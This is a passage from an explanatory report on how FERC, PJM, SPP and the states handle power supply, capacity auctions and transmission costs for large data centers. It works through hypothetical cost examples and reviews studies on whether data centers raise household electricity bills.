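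FERC asked PJM to consider which transmission service users should take under the June suggestions. A nearby data center on the grid side of the plant's connection is not co-located, so PJM cannot simply apply the co-location rules to it. The data center could take ordinary network service, or one of the contract demand services if FERC extends them to users that connect in the ordinary way.

### Which plants suit a data center

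A gas plant can run day and night and adjust its output to a changing forecast, so it fits the matched-output service well. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas or hydrogen without burning it, come in small units that a developer can add as the data center grows. Batteries can cover brief gaps but need another source to recharge them. A solar plant's output would seldom exceed a large data center's demand, but the data center would need another supply every night.

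Suppliers of nearly all of these commented on Wright's proposal, including the fuel cell makers Bloom Energy and FuelCell Energy, the battery company Fluence, Enchanted Rock, and the nuclear developers Oklo and Helion. Their interest shows that they expect a market, but it is little evidence of how much equipment data centers have ordered.

SPP's process accepts new plants and additions to existing ones. A nuclear plant that increased its capacity could therefore qualify, but a contract for its existing output, like Amazon's at Susquehanna, would not. SPP requires new plants to begin operating within five years of signing a study agreement, which leaves time for slow deliveries. But because gas turbines and transformers are in short supply, a faster study may save little time. If a developer has already ordered a turbine that takes three years to arrive, finishing the study seven months earlier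 may not open the plant any sooner.

Burning gas also contributes to climate change. A plant running at 350 MW all year would generate about 3.1 million megawatt-hours. An efficient gas plant typically emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which would amount to about 1.2 million tonnes over the year. The net effect would be smaller if the data center would otherwise have drawn on other gas plants through the grid, and larger if it would have waited for cleaner power. The June suggestions do not favor any fuel.

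### Whether paired plants jump the queue

Paired plants can get an agreement in five months, and developers that have waited years for an ordinary connection may object. SPP argued, and FERC accepted, that paired plants do not take priority over requests already in the ordinary queue. SPP leaves them out of the ordinary studies until it has updated its planning models, so they should not raise costs for projects already waiting or force SPP to restudy them. Outside consultants do most of the work, and the paired plants' developers pay for it.

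These protections are strongest for projects already in the queue. Once SPP adds a paired plant to its models, it treats the plant as an existing generator, and later applicants have to account for it. The limit on the plant's output should keep the effect on them small while the agreement lasts. The solar industry's trade group backed the process but said SPP must keep enough staff and resources on the ordinary queue.

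A joint study can also help some companies more than others. In October 2026, MISO proposed one for users above 200 MW and new plants in the same zone, generally a single state (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). Critics said it lacked protection for ratepayers and favored utilities that own power plants over independent producers (Howland, 2026, *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO’s large load-generation study plan*). The zones also make MISO's plan quite different from SPP's. A plant and a data center at opposite ends of a state may use many of the same lines as other customers, so planners cannot assume their effects stay local.

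PJM has gone further and proposed studying all new plants and large users together, which it says would cut the process from two years to one (PJM, 2026). That would remove the separate queues but make each applicant part of a much larger study. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that this would slow down both new plants and new users. PJM also has an expedited queue for a few large plants, which is separate from the matched-output service FERC suggested.

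### Existing plants and other customers

FERC's suggestions are for new plants, but the shared connection could still take power away from existing customers. In the earlier example, the 1,000 MW plant normally sends all its power to the grid while the new 400 MW plant serves the 350 MW data center. If the new plant failed and the old one supplied the data center instead, only 650 MW would be left for everyone else. The site would still be well within its limit, which only caps how much power it sends out.

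The old plant's commitments to supply other customers could prevent this, as could the terms of the data center's transmission service. PJM's interim service, for example, protects capacity that a co-located plant has committed to the region. Wright had proposed a separate study requirement for permanent transfers of output.

FERC asked PJM whether the new paired plants could sell energy and other services in its markets and whether they would count toward the region's generating capacity. If PJM plans for the data center's full demand but does not count its plant, other customers may have to pay for capacity that the site already has. If PJM counts the full 400 MW but the connection agreement limits the plant to 350 MW, the region could be 50 MW short when it needs the plant most.

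## Whether there will be enough generation

A faster connection lets a data center draw power sooner but doesn't add supply. FERC's suggestions for paired plants could bring in some new generation, but developers would be free to ignore them. In its order to PJM, FERC wrote that large users appear to be arriving faster than new power plants, which threatens reliability and raises costs for other customers. FERC did not propose a remedy, but it told PJM to report on PJM's own efforts.

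Resource adequacy is the industry's term for having enough generation and controllable demand to meet peak use, with a margin for breakdowns and extreme weather. PJM aims to have enough supply that shortages force it to cut off customers no more than once in ten years. To meet that standard, it wants about 20 percent more capacity than its forecast peak.

### How a capacity auction turns scarcity into a price

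PJM buys most of its capacity at auction. Power plant owners promise that their plants will be available during a future year, and PJM pays them for that promise on top of what they earn by selling electricity. PJM charges the cost to utilities and other electricity suppliers, which generally pass it on to their customers.

PJM accepts offers, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough capacity. As Energy Central explains, every seller then receives the price of the last offer PJM accepted.

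Suppose a small region needs 900 MW. Owners offer 800 MW at $50 per megawatt per day, 100 MW at $150 and another 100 MW at $300. The grid operator accepts the first two offers and pays $150 for all 900 MW, a total of $135,000 a day.

Now a data center adds 100 MW of demand. The operator has to accept the third offer and pay $300 a day for each of the 1,000 MW, or $300,000 a day in total. Demand has grown by 11 percent, but the total cost has more than doubled. The data center pays $30,000, and the existing customers pay $270,000, twice as much as before for the same 900 MW. If a second data center arrived, there would be no offers left, and the price would rise to the highest level the rules allow.

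Analysts can estimate how much data centers add to the bill by simulating the auction without them. In this example, the first data center would account for $165,000 a day, or 55 percent of the cost, although it needs a tenth of the capacity.

Shares of the cost estimated this way can add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose a 100 MW plant that would have offered its capacity at $50 had closed the year before. If it had stayed open, the price would have been $150 even with the data center, and the total cost $150,000. By the same method, the closure accounts for half of the cost and the data center for more than half. The simulation also assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers without the data center, though some might have closed old plants for lack of buyers.

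### PJM's recent auctions

PJM's capacity price has risen more than elevenfold in four auctions. Each auction covers a year that starts in June.

| Year of supply | Price per MW per day | Supply compared with PJM's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | Enough |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 in much of the region | Enough |
| 2026/27 | $329.17, the maximum | Enough |
| 2027/28 | $333.44, the maximum | 6,623 MW short |
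| 2028/29 | $325, the maximum | 6,831 MW short |

PJM's *Tighter Supply/Demand Balance Drives Higher Pricing Across the Region* reports the first big increase in capacity prices, and OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* compares the last three prices. Capacity for a 500 MW data center would have cost about $5 million a year at the 2024/25 price and $59 million at the 2028/29 price, excluding its share of the extra reserves.

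PJM (2025) announced the first region-wide shortfall in December 2025, and PJM (2026) announced the second on 14 July 2026, less than a month after FERC's orders. Each auction cost $16.4 billion at the clearing price, although customers whose suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts do not pay all of that.

PJM still expects a reserve margin of 14.7 percent in 2028, so the shortfall does not mean that it will have to cut off customers that year. But it would have less spare capacity if several plants failed during a heat wave.

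High prices have brought in little new supply so far. The July auction attracted 525 MW from new plants and plant expansions, about enough for one large data center. Utility Dive reported that the previous auction had attracted 774 MW. PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by about 2,000 MW between the two auctions.

### The price collar

The last three prices would probably have been higher without a limit. PJM and the region's governors worked out a price cap and floor, together called the price collar, and FERC approved them. The cap protects customers from extreme prices, and the floor gives investors some assurance that prices will not collapse after they build a plant. The collar covers four auctions, the last scheduled for December 2026.

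PJM and Pennsylvania's utility commission had earlier drafted terms that would have set the maximum price at about $550, starting with the July 2026 auction. At that price, the same capacity would have cost about $11 billion more.

Removing the price cap in PJM's July auction could not have added much supply in the short term. Owners offered 139,595 MW in total, so PJM would still have been more than 5,500 MW short if it had bought everything. A higher price might have brought a few more offers from existing plants, but the auction took place less than two years before the supply year, too late to start planning a large gas plant. Critics argue that price caps discourage the investment a region in shortage needs. The cap could matter more for plants that would open in the 2030s, because their owners have to guess whether high prices will last.

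### What PJM told FERC in July 2026

The 30-day report on PJM's proposals had to include dates for filings and important votes. PJM also had to list its other efforts to add power plants faster. FERC welcomed the work already under way but worried that it might "fall short" as old plants closed.

PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026), filed on 20 July, mostly describes work that began before FERC's order. PJM, its market monitor and its members had produced 24 proposals: 13 for a special purchase of capacity and 11 for serving large users when the region is short of capacity. Members held advisory votes on the proposals on 30 June, and PJM's board was still deciding what to file.

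PJM also listed four changes that FERC had already accepted to connect generation faster. They include letting a new plant take over the connection rights of a closing plant, and letting owners expand a site that does not use all of its connection. PJM was also exploring whether some plants in the last phase of their studies could start generating before the studies were finished.

The report included the schedule FERC had requested but no estimate of how many megawatts these efforts would add by 2028. It was for information only, so FERC did not have to approve it.

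### Bringing new capacity voluntarily

PJM's board had chosen its main measures in January 2026. In a letter to members, PJM (2026) announced a voluntary option called "bring your own new generation", a plan to curtail new large users that did not bring new generation, and a special purchase of capacity. PJM describes the purchase and its support for private contracts as consistent with the statement of principles that the White House and the region's governors issued that month.

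A data center that brings its own generation adds to the region's total supply. It can contract for that generation instead of building a plant, and PJM later widened the option from generation to "capacity", so storage counts too. In June 2026 PJM also began matching large users with companies willing to build new generation or storage, or to run programs that cut demand. Such contracts often last ten years or more, which gives the builder a steadier income than an auction that sets the price one year at a time.

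The option is voluntary, so it does not guarantee any particular amount of supply. But under PJM's plan, data centers without new capacity would have been the first to lose power in a shortage.

### Connect and manage

PJM first called its curtailment plan "connect and manage" and later renamed it Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It would have let new data centers connect even when the region lacked the generation to serve them at all times. During a shortage, PJM would have cut their demand before calling on its emergency programs, in which other customers agree to use less.

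The plan would have applied only to the part of a data center's demand not covered by new capacity. For example, if a 500 MW data center had contracted for 300 MW of new capacity, 200 MW would have been exposed to cuts, again leaving out reserves. Capacity from the special purchase would also have counted. The plan excluded areas where utilities arrange their own capacity outside the auction, according to PJM's 13 August filing (PJM, 2026).

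According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*, PJM would have told each affected zone how much to reduce power use. The states and local distribution companies, not PJM, would have decided how to divide the cuts among customers, including which data centers to cut.

Unlike the flexible services in FERC's June order, these cuts would not have been optional for a data center that brought no capacity.

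FERC rejected most of the plan in October, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). *Strike Two* (2026), in the gas industry newsletter Marcellus Drilling News, reports that two small parts survived. The decision left curtailment largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

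The ruling weakened data centers' incentive to bring new capacity. A data center that relies on the region's existing plants saves the cost of a long-term contract, and in a shortage it would no longer automatically lose power before one that paid for a new plant. States could restore that order through their own rules, but a shortage usually affects several states at once, and they might not all do so.

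### The expedited queue for power plants

On 9 June 2026 FERC accepted PJM's expedited queue for large new plants and expansions. PJM will consider up to ten requests a year for two years, according to *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* (Howland, 2026). Each project must be at least 250 MW, be able to open within three years, and have a state's sponsorship.

Twenty projects of the minimum size would add 5,000 MW, less than the July shortfall. PJM would count only part of that, because it credits each plant's capacity according to how reliably the plant performs when the system is under most strain. Larger plants could more than fill the gap, but a project that applied in late 2026 and took the full three years would miss the entire 2028/29 supply year.

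### The backstop procurement

PJM therefore wants to buy the missing capacity in a one-time auction called the reliability backstop procurement. The White House had asked for such an auction, and in April 2026 FERC's commissioners criticized PJM's handling of the request, according to *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking* (Camacho, 2026).

PJM filed its proposal around the end of July and planned to accept auction offers from 30 September to 21 October. On 29 September, FERC suspended the plan for five months. PJM says FERC "largely accepted" the proposal. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) calls the decision partial approval and reports that FERC was concerned about how PJM would divide the cost. The Energy Department sided with FERC and urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to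 Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October. It would accept offers from 1 to 28 March 2027 and announce the results on 10 May, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). PJM has therefore not yet bought any capacity this way, although its July announcement had indicated a purchase in September.

The winners would get contracts of up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. That is 71 percent above the cap in the July auction, and buying 6,800 MW at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Only the winning plants would receive the higher price, whereas raising the price by the same amount in the ordinary auction would raise the payment to every plant in the region.

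PJM would divide the cost among its zones according to how much demand from large users grows in each one between the summer of 2026 and the 2028/29 supply year. If one zone accounted for half of the total growth, the companies supplying its customers would pay half of the cost. Data centers that reached full demand before the summer of 2026 would add nothing to their zone's share, even though they also contribute to the shortage.

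PJM would bill those suppliers, not data centers directly. A supplier could spread the cost over all its customers unless state regulators prevented it. PJM said the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

The purchase may be much smaller than PJM first expected. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said it could be as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large users (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). PJM will recalculate the amount before buying, and will subtract capacity that data centers have secured through private contracts.

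If Jefferies is right, more than 90 percent of the planned purchase was for demand that utilities no longer expect by 2028/29. Projects may have been delayed or failed, or the original forecasts may have counted the same data center twice. Utilities also have a new reason to be cautious, because under PJM's plan a higher forecast would mean a bigger bill for their zone. That should discourage inflated forecasts, but it could also lead some utilities to report too little growth and leave the region short of generation again.

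### Should data centers wait for new power plants?

PJM's market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it has both the transmission and the generation to serve them reliably. FERC unanimously denied the complaint in early 2026, finding that the monitor had not proved PJM's tariff unlawful, according to *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), a summary from New York's reliability council (NYSRC). FERC did not find that PJM had enough generation. It said it was considering the same issues in other cases, RTO Insider reported.

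Making data centers wait would protect existing customers from shortages and from the price increases in the earlier example. It would also give data center companies a strong reason to pay for new plants. But PJM would have to use forecasts that can change drastically within months to decide who waits. A strict rule would also delay data centers willing to shut down during the few hours when the region runs short.

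The opposing view is that high prices will bring in new plants and flexible demand can cover the gap until they open. The auctions so far provide little evidence that high prices bring in new plants, though developers have had only about two years to respond and could not count on prices above the cap. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) calls the present a "transition gap" in which demand has temporarily outgrown construction. Calling the gap temporary may be optimistic, because PJM (2026) also projects up to 70 GW of additional demand from large users by 2038, equal to nearly half the capacity it has secured for 2028/29.

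Flexible demand could work sooner. PJM would buy no capacity for non-firm users, so if fourteen 500 MW data centers in its forecast chose non-firm service, it would have 7,000 MW less demand to cover, slightly more than the July shortfall. But non-firm service may not start until 2029, and may never cover data centers that connect in the ordinary way. Flexibility also becomes less useful as demand grows, because power would have to be cut for more hours. A data center might accept cuts for 50 hours a year, but probably not for 1,000.

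In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and they blame PJM's models and auction design more than data centers for higher bills. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy forecasts, so it has an interest in finding fault with PJM's. Even so, the sudden drop in utilities' forecasts shows that PJM's estimate of the shortage depends heavily on uncertain assumptions.

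Exelon has asked FERC to order PJM to hold a "prompt" capacity auction, one held shortly before the supply year (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). By then PJM would know which data centers were nearly finished, so it would be less likely to buy capacity for projects that never open. But developers would have no time to build a plant in response to the price, so they would need some other assurance before starting.

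PJM is considering that problem in a wider review of its market. One option is to require long-term contracts for the vast majority of demand. Another would let areas within PJM choose different levels of reliability, so that some could pay less and accept a greater risk of power cuts. Under a third option, plants would earn more from selling electricity and reserves and depend less on capacity payments. PJM expects to file a proposal with FERC in 2027.

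## Who pays for the grid upgrades

Data centers can also raise other customers' bills by requiring upgrades to the transmission grid. When a data center needs a new line or a bigger transformer, the transmission owner usually spreads the cost over all customers in its area. A data center that uses a lot of power for decades may pay back more than the upgrade cost. But if the data center never opens, other customers pay for equipment they didn't need.

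In June 2026, FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff appears unlawful because it does too little to stop upgrade costs from shifting between transmission customers. The order suggested two remedies but put neither into effect: public data on the upgrades that large users need, and a standard agreement that guarantees a minimum payment.

### From a transmission line to a household bill

Each transmission owner has a revenue requirement, the amount it may collect in a year to cover maintenance, taxes, the gradual repayment of construction costs and a return for lenders and shareholders. In PJM, owners recalculate this amount every year with a formula on file with FERC. The yearly rate per megawatt is the revenue requirement divided by the peak demand in the owner's zone. Each transmission customer, usually a utility, pays that rate on its own demand at the time of the peak.

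State regulators then decide how the utility collects the money from households, shops and factories. They can create a separate customer class for data centers, but they cannot change the transmission rate.

PJM's tariff requires anyone who makes a new request for transmission service to pay for 100 percent of the upgrades that the request makes necessary. But a data center usually joins the grid under its utility's existing service. The local transmission owner then adds the cost of the upgrades to its revenue requirement, so every transmission customer in the zone helps pay for them.

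### A hypothetical 1,000 MW data center

Suppose a zone has a revenue requirement of $1 billion a year and a peak demand of 10,000 MW, so the rate is $100,000 per megawatt per year. A developer plans a 1,000 MW data center that would run at full power during the peak.

| Case | Yearly cost to recover | Demand that shares it | Rate per MW | Existing customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,000 million | 10,000 MW | $100,000 | $1,000 million |
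| Upgrade adds $100 million, data center arrives in full | $1,100 million | 11,000 MW | $100,000 | $1,000 million |
| Upgrade adds $100 million, data center never opens | $1,100 million | 10,000 MW | $110,000 | $1,100 million |
| Same, but with a guaranteed payment of $100 million | $1,000 million | 10,000 MW | $100,000 | $1,000 million |
| Upgrade adds $200 million, data center arrives in full | $1,200 million | 11,000 MW | $109,091 | $1,091 million |
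| Upgrade adds $20 million, data center arrives in full | $1,020 million | 11,000 MW | $92,727 | $927 million |

These are yearly costs. The owner recovers the money spent on an upgrade over decades, so an upgrade that adds $100 million a year would cost several times that amount to build.

The guaranteed payment removes the rate increase only if it is large enough and the transmission owner subtracts it from the revenue requirement. If the developer guaranteed payment for only 75 percent of the planned demand, or $75 million, and the data center failed to open, the rate would still rise to $102,500.

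A guarantee at the ordinary rate does not reduce what existing customers pay for the $200 million upgrade. The data center opens on time and pays about $109 million a year, more than the guarantee requires, but existing customers pay the other $91 million. With the $20 million upgrade, existing customers save $73 million a year. Whether a data center raises or lowers other customers' bills therefore depends heavily on how much new transmission it needs per megawatt it uses.

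### Lines that serve several zones

Some projects serve more than one zone. For the largest lines it plans for reliability, PJM splits half of the cost among zones based on their shares of peak demand and the other half based on how much each zone uses the line, which it estimates with a model of power flows. For lower-voltage regional projects, it splits the entire cost based on estimated use.

Suppose a regional line costs $100 million a year. A zone with 10 percent of PJM's peak demand and 40 percent of the line's use would pay $5 million for its demand and $20 million for its use, or $25 million in total. Another zone with the same demand that did not use the line would still pay $5 million.

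Maryland's ratepayer advocate filed a complaint at FERC arguing that PJM improperly charges customers for data center-driven projects that do not benefit them, according to Howland (2026), in *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*. Most of the data centers are outside the state. *Don't Blame Data Centers for PJM's Failures*, a Taxpayers Protection Alliance commentary critical of PJM, puts the disputed amount at roughly $2 billion.

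FERC did not change the regional methods for dividing costs in June, and it wrote that its finding on cost recovery agreements was not meant to call them into question. PJM could therefore adopt both of FERC's remedies and still charge Maryland the same share. Pennsylvania's consumer advocate objected that under these methods customers can pay data centers' costs even when no project is speculative, according to Utility Dive's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

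The cost of a regional line is harder to assign than the cost of a local one. *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) quotes an expert who said that local projects are fairly easy to trace to a specific data center, while regional upgrades raise more complex questions about who benefits. See (2026) wrote in *Commissioner See’s Remarks* that costs should go to the customers who "drive or benefit from grid upgrades". For a regional line, the customers who drive the upgrade may not be the ones who benefit. For example, PJM may build a line because of a data center in Virginia, and the line may also make the supply in Maryland more reliable.

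### Public data on what large users cost

PJM already publishes a list of transmission projects with the cost, status and main reason for each, such as load growth. FERC found that the list does not appear to show which projects are needed for large users. It suggested that PJM create one searchable page showing the total demand that large users have proposed in each zone, the upgrades each request needs, and their estimated costs. PJM and the transmission owners would have to update the page regularly.

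State regulators want the data so they can charge the right retail customers. In a February 2026 meeting with FERC, the chair of Iowa's commission said that a state must be able to see what caused a cost to assign it to whoever caused it. Virginia's chair also asked for more openness from grid operators.

FERC's suggestion covers only upgrades that transmission owners plan locally. FERC reasoned that regional planning must already meet extra requirements, including looking for cheaper or more efficient projects. But the Maryland dispute is about regional lines, and local upgrades are already easier to trace. Developers may also object that the data would reveal their plans, since a large upgrade at a small substation could show where a data center will be. FERC asked PJM to look for ways to protect confidential information.

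### A standard agreement to pay

The second remedy is a cost recovery agreement among PJM, the transmission owner and the eligible customer, which is usually the data center's utility. The customer's minimum payment would go toward the transmission owner's revenue requirement.

FERC's preliminary view is that the minimum should depend on the number of megawatts requested, because planners use that number to determine which upgrades are necessary. FERC is open to other methods, such as one that allows for the years when a new data center is still growing. The customer would also have to provide financial security for the whole obligation, but could count any security the data center had already posted under a retail contract.

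FERC expects transmission owners to credit the payments toward their revenue requirements and suggests that they show the credit in a separate worksheet each year. Without the credit, the owner in the hypothetical zone would collect $100 million from the guarantee and the same $100 million again from everyone else.

The credit is also a reason FERC does not think state rules are enough. A state can make a data center pay its utility a minimum amount, but the utility may not have to pass the money on to other wholesale customers. Buckeye Power, the Ohio cooperative supplier, told FERC that retail tariffs do not protect wholesale customers from the cost of unneeded lines. TAPS, a group of utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines, said FERC could not rely on transmission owners to offer protection voluntarily.

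Since the utility would normally sign the agreement, it would need an equally strong contract with the data center. Otherwise the utility, and perhaps its other retail customers, would have to cover any shortfall if the project failed. FERC asked whether a direct agreement between the data center and the transmission owner could replace the standard one, provided it protects other customers at least as well. FERC did not propose a length for the agreements or an amount of security, and it asked for suggestions on the minimum payment.

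### Average cost or full cost

FERC wants the minimum payment to be "commensurate with the costs incurred", including the cost of upgrades, but it also wants to base the payment on megawatts. These two aims can conflict. In the hypothetical zone, 1,000 MW at the original rate comes to $100 million, which covers all of the cheaper upgrade but only half of the $200 million one.

In July, ratepayer advocates from Delaware, Illinois, Maryland and Ohio asked FERC to accept an agreement only if the customer pays the full cost of the upgrades it needs, according to Utility Dive. They argued that each new upgrade charged to the zone before FERC acts adds another cost shift.

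Commissioner Chang has suggested that new users pay the ordinary rate or the cost of their own upgrades, whichever is higher. Under that rule, the hypothetical data center would pay $200 million a year for the expensive upgrade, and other customers' rate would stay at $100,000. If it needed the $20 million upgrade instead, it would pay the ordinary charge of about $93 million, and other customers would keep their savings.

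FirstEnergy, which owns utilities in several PJM states, asked FERC shortly before the June orders to make data centers pay for their transmission connections. Howland (2026) reported in *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection* that the company took its method from gas pipeline regulation. FERC's long-standing policy for pipelines is that existing customers should not subsidize an expansion built for new ones.

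Planners would still have to decide which data center to charge for each upgrade. If a second data center connects to a line that the first one paid for, the first may want some of its money back. An old line might have needed replacing anyway. Similar disputes arise over power plant connections, and they take time that developers do not want to lose. Charging the average rate avoids most of these disputes, but existing customers then bear the risk of an expensive upgrade.

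### The agreements utilities have already signed

Some utilities had begun to sign such agreements before FERC's June orders. Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) calls its version a transmission security agreement. For projects above 50 MW, ComEd requires a commitment to ten years of payments, whether or not the project uses the grid as planned. The first eight agreements cover more than 6.5 GW of demand and more than $2 billion in transmission charges over ten years, according to T&D World's *ComEd Announces New Transmission Security Agreements* (2026).

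Under these contracts, the data center's developer deals directly with the transmission owner and pays on a schedule that rises as the data center grows. The developer also posts security, makes up any shortfall and owes a fee if it cancels. FERC (2026) accepted ComEd's agreement with Aligned Data Centers in February. Aligned will be a retail customer under state regulation, but ComEd filed the contract with FERC because it could affect transmission rates. Utility Dive reported that FERC approved five more agreements in March, with developers including Equinix and QTS.

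FERC did not check whether the payments in the Aligned agreement would cover the cost of serving the data center. Under the Mobile-Sierra doctrine, it presumes that a contract is lawful if experienced companies negotiated it freely. Chang agreed to accept the contract on that basis, but explained in a statement that other customers could still lose money. The contract does not identify any upgrades, and ComEd promises in it to support charging all its transmission customers for them.

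Chang gave the example of a 600 MW data center that guarantees payment for 75 percent of its demand, or 450 MW. If it used no more than that and needed more than about $200 million of upgrades, other customers' rates would rise. The guarantee also runs for only eight to ten years, while transmission equipment may last 40. If the data center left after ten years, other customers would have to pay the remaining cost of the upgrades.

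ComEd replied that 6,700 MW of new demand would require $950 million of upgrades and lower the rate for everyone else. Chang pointed out that the estimate was preliminary, might leave out more than $20 million a year in depreciation, and assumed that every data center would pay for its full demand. Even so, ComEd has some room for error. Guarantees covering 75 percent of the new demand, or 5,025 MW, would support about $2.2 billion of upgrades at the break-even point in Chang's example, more than twice ComEd's estimate. This rough comparison applies only to the group as a whole and only while the guarantees last. A single data center that needed a long new line could still cost other customers money.

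Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that FERC should have held hearings before approving ComEd's contracts. In August, one of the developers, PowerHouse Hillwood, accused ComEd of using monopoly power to quash an agreement for an Illinois data center (Howland 2026, *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*). Microsoft complained separately that agreements in Wisconsin fail to protect ratepayers.

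PECO, Exelon's utility in the Philadelphia area, has a similar agreement with Amazon. PJM's market monitor asked FERC to consider how Amazon's data center would affect the cost of generation, but FERC ruled that this was outside the scope of the case, Utility Dive reported. The agreements therefore don't address capacity prices.

### State tariffs for large users

States can add their own protections to the retail contract. A special rate plan in Kansas requires large users to make minimum payments toward transmission costs. Delmarva Power, another Exelon utility, has proposed a separate class for customers that use 25 MW or more, with additional requirements for those that use 50 MW or more.

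Indiana passed a law in 2025, House Enrolled Act 1007, to protect existing customers when very large ones connect. AES Indiana used the law for a long-term contract with Google, and says Google will pay for substations and lines that also strengthen the grid for others. The state commission issued its order in the case on 7 October 2026.

*AI Data Center Build-Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers*, from the Indiana consumer group Citizens Action Coalition, lists costs that the group says are going to other customers. They include $216 million of upgrades for a Meta data center in Duke Energy's territory and more than $400 million to connect Google and Amazon sites. The group also lists $896 million of transmission upgrades for another Meta site, with $627 million assigned to Wabash Valley Power Alliance, a cooperative supplier. Meta may be paying that share, but the group cannot tell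 because the contract is confidential.

A state tariff works best when the data center, the upgrade and the customers who might pay for it are all in one state. Some PJM zones cross state borders, so a state regulator may control only part of the bill. Kansas's commission told FERC that its rate plan cannot protect customers from paying for regional lines built for data centers that never open.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

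Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies guarantee that their data centers will not increase household electricity costs. They promise to build, bring or buy the generation they need, and to pay for all new delivery infrastructure serving their data centers. They also promise to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not".

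Taken literally, the pledge goes further than the megawatt-based payment FERC suggested. In the hypothetical zone, a company that paid for all the infrastructure serving its data center would owe the full $200 million a year for the expensive upgrade. But the pledge is voluntary. *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes it as "industry self-commitment" rather than new legal mandates. A household whose bill went up could not use the pledge to claim a refund from FERC. The promises become enforceable when a company puts them into a contract or a regulator puts them into a tariff.

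The pledge also leaves out many developers. None of the five companies whose ComEd agreements FERC approved in March signed it, although some may lease their buildings to some of the seven companies that did. FERC called the pledge encouraging, and Commissioner LaCerte expected PJM's proposals to fit with it. Chang warned that voluntary commitments may not protect customers well enough.

### Have data centers raised bills so far?

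Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in AI data centers, welcomed the June orders. It said large new users would help pay for infrastructure and lower rates for everyone (quoted in Tamborrino and Kirkland, 2026, *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers*). Nvidia has an obvious interest, but several studies covering recent years support its claim.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared states between 2019 and 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that states where demand jumped had lower prices overall, and that the biggest causes of rising rates were poles, wires and other equipment. Transmission costs nearly tripled between 2005 and 2024, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Centers Not Driving Electricity Price Increases, Grid Costs Are* (2025), which summarizes a Washington Post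 report on the study. Much of that increase came before the AI boom.

Comparing states can mislead, because data centers tend to choose places where power is already cheap. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), a paper from the Electric Power Research Institute, tried to correct for this. It estimated that between 2015 and 2024, doubling the data center capacity in an area lowered residential prices by about 4 percent. The paper attributes this to more users sharing the fixed costs, as in the hypothetical case with the $20 million upgrade.

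Other results are less favorable. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consulting firm E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in retail rates in some US counties after the first data center arrived. It also cites a later Berkeley Lab study that linked growth to lower rates everywhere except in PJM's region, where data centers are most concentrated. Higher capacity prices are one likely reason for that exception, so it does not prove that transmission costs are the cause.

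The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) provides the strongest evidence on transmission. It used utility filings to identify $4.3 billion of projects in seven PJM states that utilities had approval in 2024 to build solely to connect data centers. All customers in a utility's area typically share the cost of such local projects. Utility Dive reported that the study's author calls this a "regulatory gap". The $4.3 billion is the cost of the projects, not an annual charge, and does not subtract what the data centers will pay back through their own transmission charges. Other customers could have to cover that amount if the data centers do not come.

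*Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard paper (Martin and Peskoe 2025), argues that the problem goes beyond failed projects. Utilities compete to attract data centers, and they can offer discounts to technology companies and recover the money from their other customers. The price studies do not rule this out, because average prices could fall in many states even if some utilities did it.

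The studies that found lower prices also end in 2024, and much of the demand growth they covered could use spare capacity on the existing grid. The Berkeley Lab and Brattle researchers cautioned that the lower prices may not last if utilities have to expand quickly. AES Ohio, which expects its peak demand to nearly triple, is unlikely to have that much spare capacity. Past savings are therefore weak evidence that the next wave of data centers will lower bills in PJM, especially where each one needs a new high-voltage line.

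## Where federal authority ends and state authority begins

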